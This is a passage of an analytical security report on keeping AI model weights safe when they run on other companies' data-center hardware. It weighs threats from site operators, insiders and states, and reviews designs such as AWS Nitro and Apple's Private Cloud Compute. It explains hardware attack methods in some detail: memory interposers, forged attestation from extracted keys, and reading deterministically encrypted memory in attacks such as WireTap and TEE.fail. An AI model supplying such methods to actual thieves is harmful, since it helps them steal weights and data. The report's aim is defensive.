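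In late 2022, AWS hired the British security consultancy NCC Group to review this design. *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, by AWS vice president Anthony Liguori, lists the seven claims under review. Three are that AWS employees have no way to log in to a server, read customers' encrypted storage, or read encrypted network traffic. Three more are that administrative commands cannot reach customer content, always require authorization, and are always logged. The remaining claim is that servers can run only software that AWS has tested and signed.

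NCC Group's consultants found that the architecture fully supported all seven claims. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of their report, describes how they reached that judgment. They interviewed several senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read internal design documents on an AWS system without taking copies. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine in depth how AWS had built individual components. They found no gap in the design, as AWS presented it, that would undermine the claims, but they did not confirm that AWS built the system that way.

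Redford and Kuan's assignment did not include physical security, so they excluded the data-center environment and its physical controls, along with the Nitro cards, the hypervisor and the firmware. Their analysis involved secure startup and the cards, but they either excluded the question of how these would withstand a physical attacker or left it to another study. The review is good evidence that Amazon designed Nitro to keep its administrators away from customer data, but it does not show whether Nitro would withstand a technician with an interposer.

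A later NCC Group review covered the control system for AWS's managed Kubernetes service, which runs customers' software containers. The claims AWS lists from that review again concern administrative access, logging and software releases. In its description of building security, AWS cites continuous audits and certifications from accreditation bodies in many countries and industries, but does not say what the auditors tested. They may well have checked doors, cameras and access lists. An owner would need to read the audit reports to learn whether anyone checked if a technician could open a server unobserved.

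Redford and Kuan also give a reason to trust AWS that doesn't depend on physical security. Its employees have no need to see customers' data, and it would hurt the company's business if they did. Johnson and colleagues similarly observe that cloud operators in general want to host other people's work without having access to it. This is a serious commercial motive for a large provider, because one proven theft could drive away customers worth far more than a single model. It is less reassuring when the operator is small and has few customers, or when it is hostile or acting under a court order.

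AWS's contracts allow for such orders. In its terms for Bedrock, a service for running AI models, AWS promises not to access a model that a customer has customized there, except where necessary to provide the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order. That clause does not govern weights that an AI company loads onto a rented server, but an owner should look for a similar exception in any hosting agreement. NCC Group's consultants give no assurance about later changes to AWS's policies, whether voluntary or compelled.

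An owner who relies on the building's security still has to know which building the machine is in. Intel suggests that operators use per-machine certificates to show during attestation that a server is theirs. The owner could then refuse to send a key to any server outside a trusted company's fleet. That would keep the weights off a machine in a stranger's workshop, but the owner would still depend on the operator's records to find out whether anyone had opened the server.

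## The case that the site operator is the attacker to fear

An owner who relies on the operator's records has to trust the operator, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. Critics of the vendors' exclusions start from this conflict. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, accepts that recent attacks on memory modules require physical access, but replies that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". (An enclave is another name for a TEE.)

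The technology's appeal to buyers depends on distrust of the operator. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, argues that it would attract foreign customers to American cloud services because they could verify that their data stays confidential without having to trust the data-center operator. It would also let American AI companies deploy models abroad more securely. Both groups would be relying on hardware held by an operator they distrust.

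*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, gives a malicious cloud provider as its example of a physical attacker, one who can read and write memory, tamper with any bus and, in the most sophisticated cases, extract secrets from the TEE. ANSSI observes that commercial providers often present confidential computing as equivalent to running on one's own machines, although chip vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models. It advises customers who think their provider may be hostile to switch to one they trust, or to use dedicated hardware in a place they control. ANSSI bases this advice on known software attacks as well as physical ones, and it still recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of defense.

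*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that the signed attestation report contains nothing about the operator, so a user cannot judge the risk of a physical attack. As a remedy, the forum post *Mind the Gap* proposes that the data-center operator provide a second root of trust alongside the chip maker's. Like Intel's per-machine certificates, this would help an owner avoid a machine in a stranger's workshop, but it would not protect against a malicious operator, which would be vouching for itself.

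### What possession adds

An operator can attack a server before the model's owner sends it any weights. It can take a new machine to its laboratory and spend a year trying to extract the keys that sign attestations. Failed attempts alert nobody, because the machine is not yet serving the owner's model. If the operator succeeds, it can forge attestation reports and use them to obtain the decryption key through the normal process. An extracted identity key would still work months later unless NVIDIA revoked its certificate, and NVIDIA would have no reason to do that if nobody reported a problem.

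The operator doesn't have to buy GPUs to practice on, because a company that runs thousands of them accumulates broken ones. It doesn't need to handle a working unit until its method works reliably.

Some attacks need control of the host's software as well as access to its hardware. According to an account that Schneier quotes, one attack on DDR5 memory takes three minutes, but the attacker must also have compromised the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. A technician would have to steal administrator credentials or find an accomplice to do that, while the operator already has control of the kernel because it installed the operating system.

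An operator can also take a machine out of service by claiming it is faulty, and the owner sees only that it has stopped responding. The owner could refuse to send keys to any machine that has been out of service, which would prevent an operator from modifying a server during a false repair and then returning it. But this would not protect against an operator who modified the machine before it first entered service.

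The owner could send inspectors or install cameras, but the operator controls the room between visits. Ruiloba Portilla includes cameras among the ways to check that nobody has tampered with AI chips or moved them. He notes that the cameras must be tamper-evident, that someone has to check them on site, and that a sophisticated attacker may still get around them. If an ordinary security camera sent its footage to the operator's own server, the operator would control what the owner saw.

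### Technicians and other insiders

A bribed or planted technician has only one of the site operator's advantages, which is access. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates that the DDR5 attack costs $1,000 and takes 15 minutes, and warns that brief access through an insider would be enough. A technician could carry out the attack during a repair visit.

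People with routine access sometimes steal, even for very little money. In May 2026, according to police in the Indian city of Chennai, a contractor's repairman stole 18 hard disks of official data from the state electricity board's headquarters, where he had worked for 11 months, and sold them for 75,000 rupees, less than $1,000. The New Indian Express' *One arrested for theft of 18 hard disks from TNEB headquarters* reports that officials filed a complaint about only 14 disks, 16 days after the theft. Police recovered all 18. Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs* describes an insider who took processors, memory and hard drives from Homeland Security computers and replaced them with inferior parts, so counting the computers would not have revealed the theft.

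Others have left devices behind. Digital Guardian's *Hacker Faces Jailtime After Stealing Employee, Company Data At Two Firms* describes a man who broke into a company in February 2017 and installed hardware keyloggers, which record what people type. He took more than 15,000 files on emerging technology from that company and another. RAND cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed keyloggers in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

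None of these people had to defeat a TEE. A disk from a partner site would contain encrypted weights, and a keylogger would not capture a key that passes only between the broker and a virtual machine. The cases are evidence that insiders can reach hardware and leave with parts or data, but not that they could carry out an interposer attack without crashing the server.

States have also had reason to plant technicians. RAND cites press reports that the planners of Stuxnet, the sabotage program aimed at Iran's nuclear sites, set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz plant with a USB device. A recruit may not know who is paying, since RAND notes that recruiters can lie about their identity and purpose. A technician might believe, for example, that an interposer was a diagnostic tool from the server's manufacturer.

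The risk grows with the number of people who have access. In a 2024 interview, Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND center behind the report on model weights, asked listeners to imagine 50 employees with permission to read the weights, each of whom the employer is 98 percent sure it can trust. He put the chance of a leak at almost two-thirds (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). The same calculation for 20 technicians gives about one in three. The 98 percent is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently. A technician would also have to break the hardware, whereas Nevo's employees could copy the file. But the owner of the weights has usually never met the operator's technicians, while it has at least met its own employees.

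Technology companies have already lost secrets to their own staff. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. Prosecutors accused him of uploading more than 1,000 files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023 (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The files concerned chips, networking and software rather than model weights. A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage in January 2026, and on 1 September a judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

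By the time Ding was sentenced, the judge had thrown out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. A court can thus establish that an insider stole secrets without being able to tie the theft to a state. The case also matters for any owner who relies on entry logs. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting his own company, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as though he was at the office.

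Finding a planted device depends heavily on who searches for it, as a case at OpenAI shows. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The Western Journal's *Saudi National Caught by FBI Hiding Bug in Toilet Paper*, which relies on statements from the Justice Department and OpenAI, dates the planting to around 28 September and the discovery to 30 September. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had taken weights, and the Justice Department has not named a state behind him. OpenAI's security team found the device within about two days because it swept its own building, but at a partner site the operator would do the sweeping.

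### An operator with a laboratory

There is no publicly known case of a data-center operator taking a customer's protected server to a laboratory and extracting secrets from it. The closest cases involve people who had custody of hardware and deceived those who checked on it.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people at the server maker Super Micro with smuggling at least $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the group is accused of using fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. The charges concern export controls, and the accused were not running anyone's model. If the allegation is true, an inspector can visit a site, see the expected equipment and still not know where the real servers are.

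Paperwork can be as unreliable as a visit. Staub (2025), in *ITAD employee admits to stealing and reselling devices*, reports that a driver for a computer disposal company pleaded guilty to stealing equipment, including sensitive US government devices, during jobs in 2023. He and others resold the equipment and gave customers fake certificates of destruction. An owner who accepts an operator's certificate of destruction for a GPU likewise trusts the operator not to keep the chip and its identity key.

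*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* counters that an interposer attack is "loud". Someone has to obtain the equipment, pass armed guards and biometric checks, install the device on a running system and retrieve the data, so several people know what is happening. This is a good argument against fearing an outsider or a lone technician, but an operator employs the guards and can divide the work into ordinary tasks. One employee removes a server on a repair ticket, a driver delivers it to a workshop, and only the people in the workshop know why it is there.

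Some operators might not need a laboratory to mount an attack. ANSSI found that customers of current cloud services cannot verify every step of a confidential virtual machine's startup, because the provider supplies the first firmware that runs inside it. A rogue administrator could exploit an unverified step to insert code without opening a server. An AI company that rents whole machines can close this gap by supplying its own startup software, although ANSSI says this still takes expert engineering. An operator would probably turn to physical attacks only after the company had closed the gap.

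### When a state stands behind the operator

A state can put its own people on the operator's staff. In what RAND calls candidate placement, an intelligence service trains people and helps them become strong applicants for sensitive jobs. Many employers select on similar criteria, so the service can prepare candidates before it has chosen a target. RAND's examples include Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer accused of sending confidential material to China. A service can also recruit existing staff. Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited because she opposed US policy in Central America, spied inside the American intelligence community for well over a decade. A data center is unlikely to screen its technicians more strictly than an intelligence agency does.

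Seizing the site is quicker but harder to hide. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent soldiers into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint, according to RAND. If soldiers did this at a partner site, the owner of the weights would probably notice within hours and could stop its key broker from releasing more keys. The soldiers would have the weights only in servers that were still running, and would lose them from the GPUs' memory if the power failed. They would also have the chips, with the identity keys in their fuses, but NVIDIA could revoke the chips' certificates once the owner reported the seizure.

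A secret order to the operator avoids these difficulties, and several countries have laws that require companies to help their intelligence services:

- **China.** The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret. Nevo also describes Chinese rules under which any organization with a presence in the country must report the software vulnerabilities it finds to the government, with severe penalties for telling almost anyone else.
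- **United States.** Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Congress in 2008 let the government direct communications providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad, in a way that protects the secrecy of the collection. In 2024 Congress extended the section to other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, a description that fits many data centers.
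- **United Kingdom.** The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers require telecommunications operators to maintain the technical means to assist with warrants. A company that receives such a notice may not reveal it without permission.
- **Australia.** A 2018 law lets the government require communications providers to assist its agencies, and restricts what they may say about it. It forbids demands for a "systemic weakness", but a device on one customer's server might not count as one.

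These laws differ in how well they would support an order to extract a company's weights. The Chinese duty is very broad. The American and British powers were written for communications, and a court might well refuse to apply them to a trade secret. No government is publicly known to have used any of these laws to obtain model weights, but the secrecy rules would hide such a use, so the lack of known cases gives an owner little reassurance.

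Governments have put their own equipment into private networks before. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the FBI used a wiretap tool called Carnivore, with court authorization, to monitor internet traffic at internet providers' premises. RAND lists Carnivore as an example of access that an organization's leaders knowingly permit. A memory interposer in a rented server would be more intrusive, but the operator would play much the same part in installing it.

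ANSSI concludes that confidential computing alone does not meet the requirements for protection from non-European law in SecNumCloud, its standard for cloud providers. The agency also warns of attackers powerful enough to coerce suppliers and obtain copies of the private keys stored in hardware. A state with that power over the chip maker would not need to involve the operator.

The danger depends on which governments can give the site operator orders. If an American company runs its model in an American operator's building in the United States, the government could serve an order on the company itself, so it would gain little from a physical attack on the server. The model's owner is in a much worse position when the building or the operator's parent company is in another country. If the two are in different foreign countries, the site can be subject to both governments.

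### Reputation under a secret order

The threat of losing its business, which defenders of the vendors' position cite, deters an operator from stealing only if someone can discover the theft and trace it to the right site. An owner that has loaded identical weights onto servers in ten data centers, and then finds a copy in use elsewhere, may be unable to tell which data center it came from.

A secret order weakens the deterrent further. The operator is sure to be penalized if it refuses and has only a small chance of being exposed if it complies. If the theft comes out, the operator can say that the law left it no choice, and some of its customers will accept that. A contract requiring the operator to report government demands would not help, because the same law would forbid the report.

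A company can also keep its customers' trust for decades without deserving it. In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. According to RAND, this gave them access to the classified information of dozens of countries. Those customers had stronger reasons to leave than any AI company would have, but they stayed because they did not know who owned the company. The parallel is inexact because Crypto AG made equipment and did not run data centers, but its commercial reputation gave the intelligence services cover.

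Defenders also reply that states have easier ways to steal weights. The public record supports them, since it contains no known case of anyone stealing model weights through a physical attack. RAND counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither involved an attack on hardware. Ding needed only a cloud account. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, attackers whom investigators linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in a software update and had access to their targets for about 14 months before anyone caught them. RAND also notes that physical operations carry a greater risk of arrest and often heavier penalties.

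The public record is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of RAND's national-security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. NVIDIA has offered confidential computing on GPUs only since 2023, so there has also been little time for anyone to attack it at a partner site and get caught.

Which attack is easier also depends on whether the data center is in the attacking state's own territory. A foreign service that wants weights from a guarded data center has to smuggle in people and equipment, so hacking the owner or bribing one of its researchers may well be simpler. The host state can formally demand access without risking arrest, and the operator lets its people in. If the owner reduces the number of employees who can read the weights and hardens its own network, remote attacks become harder, but the host state can still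 get in through the operator as easily as before.

An operator compelled by the order can hand over servers, logs and administrator passwords, but not the owner's decryption key, so the state's laboratory would still need a working attack that defeats the hardware or forges an attestation.

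## The case for combining trusted execution environments with a controlled site

Even an imperfect TEE forces an operator to physically attack the hardware to steal what the TEE protects. Some security designers therefore accept that a TEE cannot stop every physical attacker, but use it to reduce the number of people and programs an owner has to trust. They can then focus guards, locks and inspections on the few people who touch the hardware.

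Suppose, as in Nevo's illustration, that an employer can be 98 percent sure each employee is trustworthy, and that 200 administrators can log in to a server and ten technicians can open it. The chance that at least one of the 210 is untrustworthy is about 99 percent. If a TEE shuts out the administrators, only the ten technicians matter, and the chance falls to 18 percent. If the site also forbids anyone to open a server alone, a thief needs a dishonest partner, and the chance that the ten include at least two untrustworthy people is below 2 percent. As before, the calculation assumes each person decides independently.

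Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, argues for combining defenses because AI companies are short of time. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that these companies cannot move the chip supply chain onshore or hire only US citizens soon enough, so they need "compensating controls", with physical, supply-chain and network security making up for the gaps they cannot close. On the blog Unmitigated Risk (2026), a supporter of confidential computing concedes that the technology's record of vulnerabilities grows every year, and praises Apple for building more protection around the technology.

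### Three parties who distrust one another

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes a design for running a model on a host that the model's owner does not trust. The model owner, the user who sends in data, and the service provider who runs the machines each assume that the other two are hostile. An attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the host, network and storage.

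A loader program inside the TEE fetches and decrypts the encrypted weights. It contains no secrets, since anyone could reverse-engineer it, and all three parties can read its source code. Each party can check that the running program matches that code by compiling it independently and comparing the results.

The loader obtains the decryption key through attestation. It puts a temporary public key in its attestation report, and the key server encrypts its reply with that public key, so the host that carries the messages cannot read the reply.

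Of the three places Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare for the key server, the provider's own key service is the most convenient, but the provider has physical and network access to it. Someone who took over the owner's cloud account could also edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking any TEE. A server on the owner's premises avoids both problems, but the owner then has to build it securely, connect it to an outside network and validate attestations correctly.

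The third place to keep the key is inside the TEE, which generates it and never releases it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's top two levels as effectively requiring this. It is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage and would have to run without interruption to keep the key. At a partner site, it would also give the operator's laboratory physical access to the key server, and the owner could no longer withhold keys using a server in its own building.

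For especially risky models, the white paper suggests keeping the key server offline except when a machine has to load the weights. An operator with a forged attestation could then use it only while the server was connected, and the owner could check each request against the machines it expected to start.

### One TEE or two

Designs differ in which chips can decrypt the weights. In a two-TEE design, the CPU's TEE decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell servers work this way. In a single-TEE design, only the accelerator can obtain the key, so the CPU just forwards ciphertext and its software doesn't need to run in a TEE.

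A single-TEE design would remove a serious physical weakness, because an interposer under one of the server's memory modules would capture only encrypted weights. Intel's and AMD's exclusions of such attacks would then no longer matter for the weights, and the attacker would have to target the accelerator or its attestation key. An owner who considers the HBM package a good barrier should prefer this design if a vendor offers it.

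Some accelerators have no TEE. An operator can connect such an accelerator to the CPU's TEE, but the weights then travel to it unencrypted, and a technician with a PCIe analyzer could probably read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn in their white paper that this setup is "not airtight". The white paper also doesn't cover the links between accelerators, so an owner who follows it on a multi-GPU Hopper server still has to deal with unencrypted NVLink traffic.

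### Guarantees and inherited risks

The design relies on the provider to guarantee that the hardware isolates the TEE, that the attestation measures the software correctly, and that nobody has leaked the private key that signs the attestation. At a partner site, the party making this last guarantee also has the best opportunity to extract the key. The provider can also promise to restrict its staff's access, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that such restrictions are hard for outsiders to verify.

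The white paper separates mistakes in building the system from "systemic" risks, which come with the components. These include cold-boot and other physical attacks, side channels, flaws in the accelerator's isolation, stolen attestation keys, and hardware replaced or altered before installation. The companies say some of these systemic risks may fall outside the threat model.

They advise watching for newly disclosed vulnerabilities and installing patches promptly. For the highest security level, they cite RAND's recommendation of an expert team that searches for unknown flaws. This is sensible for firmware, but a patch cannot remove an interposer, so an owner who follows the whole design still depends on the site to keep people away from the memory sockets.

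The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose definition the white paper adopts, aims only to make access by the platform's owner or operator "not an economically or logically viable attack". A controlled site can help by making an attack slower, more expensive and easier to notice, even if it remains possible.

### How Apple inspects its servers

Since 2024, Apple has run a system along these lines called Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which answers requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The threat model in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a server who may be able to extract the data it is processing. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD exclude at least part of this from their threat models.

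Apple does not claim that its chips will always withstand such an attacker. It tries to make an attack on many servers "prohibitively expensive and likely to be discovered", and to make an attack on a few servers useless against any particular person. The first part is a chain of inspections:

1. During manufacture, Apple inventories the server's components and photographs them at high resolution. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
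2. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources. An observer from outside the company monitors the process.
3. If the server passes, Apple issues a certificate for keys rooted in a secret inside its chip. A user's device sends no data to a server without a valid certificate.

EY (2026) audited this process for the year to April 2026 and concluded that Apple's controls were effective. Each server must pass five checks to get its certificate, and people from three separate Apple teams must take part in the session that issues it. They also confirm that the devices holding Apple's signing keys have issued no certificates outside these sessions. One corrupt employee would therefore find it hard to slip an altered server into the fleet.

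These checks are strongest before a server enters service. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) warn that research on inspecting boards rarely covers implementation errors and security architecture. Even a perfect photograph of a board doesn't protect against an attacker who exploits a flaw in its design or adds a device after the inspection.

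After installation, a server's physical security depends largely on the building. Apple runs some PCC servers in colocation facilities, which house equipment for many customers. At these sites it relies on Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC for physical security. EY did not examine whether those companies had the controls Apple assumes. Apple reviews their audit reports once a year and expects them to review access rights every quarter. It also expects them to keep camera footage for 90 days, so the footage of an attack discovered after four months might be gone.

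Apple at least owns the servers in those buildings and controls what happens to them before they arrive. An AI company that rents GPUs from an operator usually does neither.

### A public log and unpredictable routing

PCC's software controls also limit what insiders can do. The servers have no remote shell for logging in from another machine. Apple records the fingerprint of every production release in a public log that it can add to but cannot secretly rewrite, and promises to publish the software itself within 90 days. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers that attest to running a release in the log, so Apple could not secretly give one server special software without breaking the attestation.

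The log does not stop someone who attacks the hardware of a server running approved software. For that case Apple uses "target diffusion", which prevents an attacker from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine:

1. The device leaves the user's identity out of the information that Apple's load balancer sees. It proves that it may use the service with a single-use credential, signed in a way that does not link it to the user.
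2. The request passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's internet address from Apple.
3. The load balancer picks a small group of servers that are likely to be free. It cannot favor a compromised server for a particular user because it does not know who is asking.
4. The device encrypts the request for that group only, so the other servers cannot decrypt it.

An attacker who wanted one politician's requests would have to compromise a large part of the fleet, or both the relay and the load balancer. Apple also designed server selection so that auditors can check it for statistical bias.

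### Prompts and weights

Target diffusion works because each user's data is on only a few servers for a short time. But the model weights are identical across the fleet and stay loaded between requests, so a thief can attack whichever machine is easiest to reach.

A larger fleet therefore reduces the share of requests that one compromised server exposes, but raises the chance that the weights are stolen. Suppose 10,000 servers each hold a full copy of a model, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of a successful physical attack in a given year. A single compromised server would expose about one request in 10,000 while the attack lasted. But the chance that at least one server is compromised during the year, which is enough to lose the weights, is 63 percent. Doubling the fleet would halve the share of requests exposed by each compromised server and raise the chance of losing the weights to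 86 percent. The attack rate is invented, and real attacks would cluster at badly guarded sites, but a successful attack at any one site would still expose the weights.

| PCC measure | Effect on a user's data | Effect on model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and certificates | Keeps altered servers out of the fleet | Same, if the owner's key server requires the certificate |
| Public software log | Exposes unauthorized software | Same, if the key server accepts only logged software |
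| Deletion after each response | Limits what a thief finds on a server | None, because the weights stay loaded |
| Target diffusion | Prevents the targeting of one user | None, because any server will do |

Apple designed PCC around five core requirements, which are about keeping users' data private and letting outsiders verify that it is. Apple also describes protecting the model files against alteration, but a thief only needs to copy them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, writes that PCC's TEE can also protect Apple's proprietary models. That is plausible against an administrator, but PCC protects weights much less than prompts against someone who physically breaks into one server.

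An owner could imitate target diffusion by splitting a model across partner sites so that none held all of it. The sites would then have to exchange intermediate results for every token, which would probably make the model too slow for most uses.

### Apple's software on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud, where Google owns and runs the servers. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes this as Apple's first use of third-party data centers. EY also found PCC servers in colocation facilities, so Apple presumably means data centers where another company also runs the machines. Google's servers combine NVIDIA GPUs, Intel CPUs with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip.

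Apple decided that confidential computing was not enough by itself. At a June conference its head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, presented a four-level scale for cloud AI, as reported in Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Only the top level covers sophisticated side-channel attacks and compromised hardware supply chains. For Google Cloud, Apple added protections of its own:

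- It keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet, which nobody can rewrite unnoticed.
- It subjects the host's software to the same scrutiny as the software inside the TEE. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Apple and Google built an open-source host system so that outsiders can inspect it.
- Where a compromised component could leak user data, its software attestation depends on at least two independent vendors.

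The last measure would make forgery harder for an outsider, who would need to defeat two companies' keys. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not break the chain. But if Google were the attacker and Titan supplied one of the two signatures, Google would need to defeat only the other company's key. Two signatures also do not protect a genuine server if someone is tapping its memory.

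In its announcement, Apple described the hardware ledger but mentioned no photographs, sealed servers or tamper switches at Google. It also said the full set of protections would arrive gradually during the summer. PCC on Google Cloud is good evidence that a customer can demand much more than a standard confidential virtual machine, but weaker evidence that the result can withstand physical attacks by the host in its own laboratory.

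This deployment is an even weaker test of protecting weights. Google and Apple (2026) announced in January that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini, and NVIDIA describes the models on these servers as custom-built by both companies. The Next Web reports that the new Siri uses a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on Blackwell B200 GPUs. Because Google helped build the model it hosts, it has much less reason to steal it than an operator hosting a competitor's model would.

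Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, also aims to keep users' data private from Google itself. Google owns the model and operates the service, so it has no outside host to hide the weights from. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes custom motherboards that help protect its servers against physical attacks, and TEEs that restrict its administrators. These are useful precautions against Google's technicians, but they do not help another company that has reason to distrust Google.

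### When one operator controls both layers

Combining a TEE with a guarded site works best when the two fail independently. If a technician defeats the hardware, a guard or camera may still catch them. But at a partner site, both the technician and the guard work for the operator. The two-person rule that brought the risk below 2 percent gives no protection if the operator sends both people to open the server.

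A government order can have the same effect. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asks what happens to PCC's guarantees if Google has to obey a government request that Apple would not. The companies have not disclosed which Google Cloud regions run PCC, so outsiders cannot tell which governments could make such a request.

To take control of physical access away from the operator, the owner could rent a locked cage inside the partner's building, put the servers there, and keep the keys. The operator would supply power, cooling and network connections from outside. Its technicians could enter only when escorted by the owner's staff, and a failed GPU would leave only after the owner had removed or destroyed the chip. A hostile operator would then lose its most useful excuse for access, a false repair. The cage would not help if the operator had altered the servers before they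 entered it, so the owner would also need to buy or inspect them itself.

A lock alone gives little protection against the building's owner, so the cage needs guards who work for the hardware's owner. Keeping two guards on duty around the clock takes 336 hours a week, or at least nine people working 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness. These guards are nine more insiders who could be bribed, but the building's operator can't order them to ignore tampering because they work for a different employer. The cost would be easier to justify at one large site than at ten small ones.

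Guards could alert the owner at once if a state sent soldiers or officials with a warrant, though they would not stop them. A host government that wanted secrecy would have to keep the guards quiet as well as the operator, and guards who are its own citizens may be subject to the same secrecy laws as the operator. Foreign guards would be harder to silence, although the government decides whether they get visas.

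Independent inspectors would cost less than permanent guards. Apple already uses an outside observer when it approves servers, and an owner could send a similar observer to a partner site without warning. As the allegations about fake equipment at Super Micro suggest, the inspector needs to confirm that the server in the room is the one serving the model. The inspector could disconnect the server and have the owner check that the matching attested machine goes offline, then open it and compare the board with photographs taken before installation.

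Between inspectors' visits, the operator would again have unsupervised access to the server. If an interposer can be installed and removed within an hour, the operator could use it without an inspector ever seeing it. An attack that needs weeks on a laboratory bench would leave a gap in the server's operation that the owner could investigate.

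## What memory-bus attacks showed, and whether one broken machine exposes others

An attacker could carry out the published attacks on server memory between two inspections. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap, which researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed in September 2025, took less than 45 minutes. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that an attacker can install in minutes.

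Five attacks published since 2024 target the CPU's memory, and none reads a GPU's HBM. They still threaten model weights, because an attacker who steals the right key from one CPU can make an unprotected computer pass the owner's checks. These attacks test the argument, made by defenders of the vendors' exclusions, that physical attacks are rare and that each one harms only the machine it touches.

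### Why deterministic encryption leaks

Intel's and AMD's server CPUs encrypt memory deterministically, so writing the same value to the same address under the same key produces the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this a major root cause of two of the five attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

Suppose a program stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address, and the answers over time are yes, no, no, yes. Someone watching the memory bus might see 7F, C2, C2, 7F (real ciphertexts are longer). They can't decrypt these, but they can tell that the first and last answers were the same. If they learn that the first answer was yes, they can read all four. Early SGX varied its encryption at every write, so the bus would have carried four unrelated values.

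Cryptographic keys can leak in the same way. To sign a message, many programs process a secret number a few bits at a time, using each piece to look up an entry in a table in memory. If each piece is four bits long, the table has 16 entries. An observer who has learned the ciphertext of every entry can recognize which one the program fetches, and can therefore recover a 256-bit secret by identifying 64 lookups. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in a conference poster on TEE.fail that they recovered an Intel key from a single signing operation.

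Programmers often protect such code by making its running time independent of the key. That doesn't help here, because the observer looks at the ciphertext rather than the timing. The Hacker News (2025) reported that WireTap also broke code protected this way.

Model weights are harder to read this way. The CPU encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each holding eight weights in a common 16-bit format. An observer would have to know in advance what each combination of eight looks like when encrypted at that address. Intel describes WireTap as building a dictionary of "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values, and weights don't fit that description. So someone tapping the memory bus while the weights pass through the CPU probably can't read them directly and would do better to steal a key.

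### Five attacks on CPU memory

*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits the information a memory module gives the processor at startup. A module that reports twice its real size gives every location a second address, which the attacker can use to get around the processor's access controls. *When Memory Lies*, the abstract of a talk on the attack, explains that server TEEs depend heavily on those controls because their encryption is static.

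CyberInsider reported that BadRAM let an attacker alter a virtual machine on AMD's SEV-SNP without the change showing up in its attestation. The attack sometimes requires no physical access, because some memory modules leave the chip that stores their size unlocked, according to *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed, letting hackers infilitrate your devices*. Intel's startup check and memory tags already protected TDX and the server version of SGX against the attack, according to *Rogue Memory*. AMD added a startup check through a firmware update.

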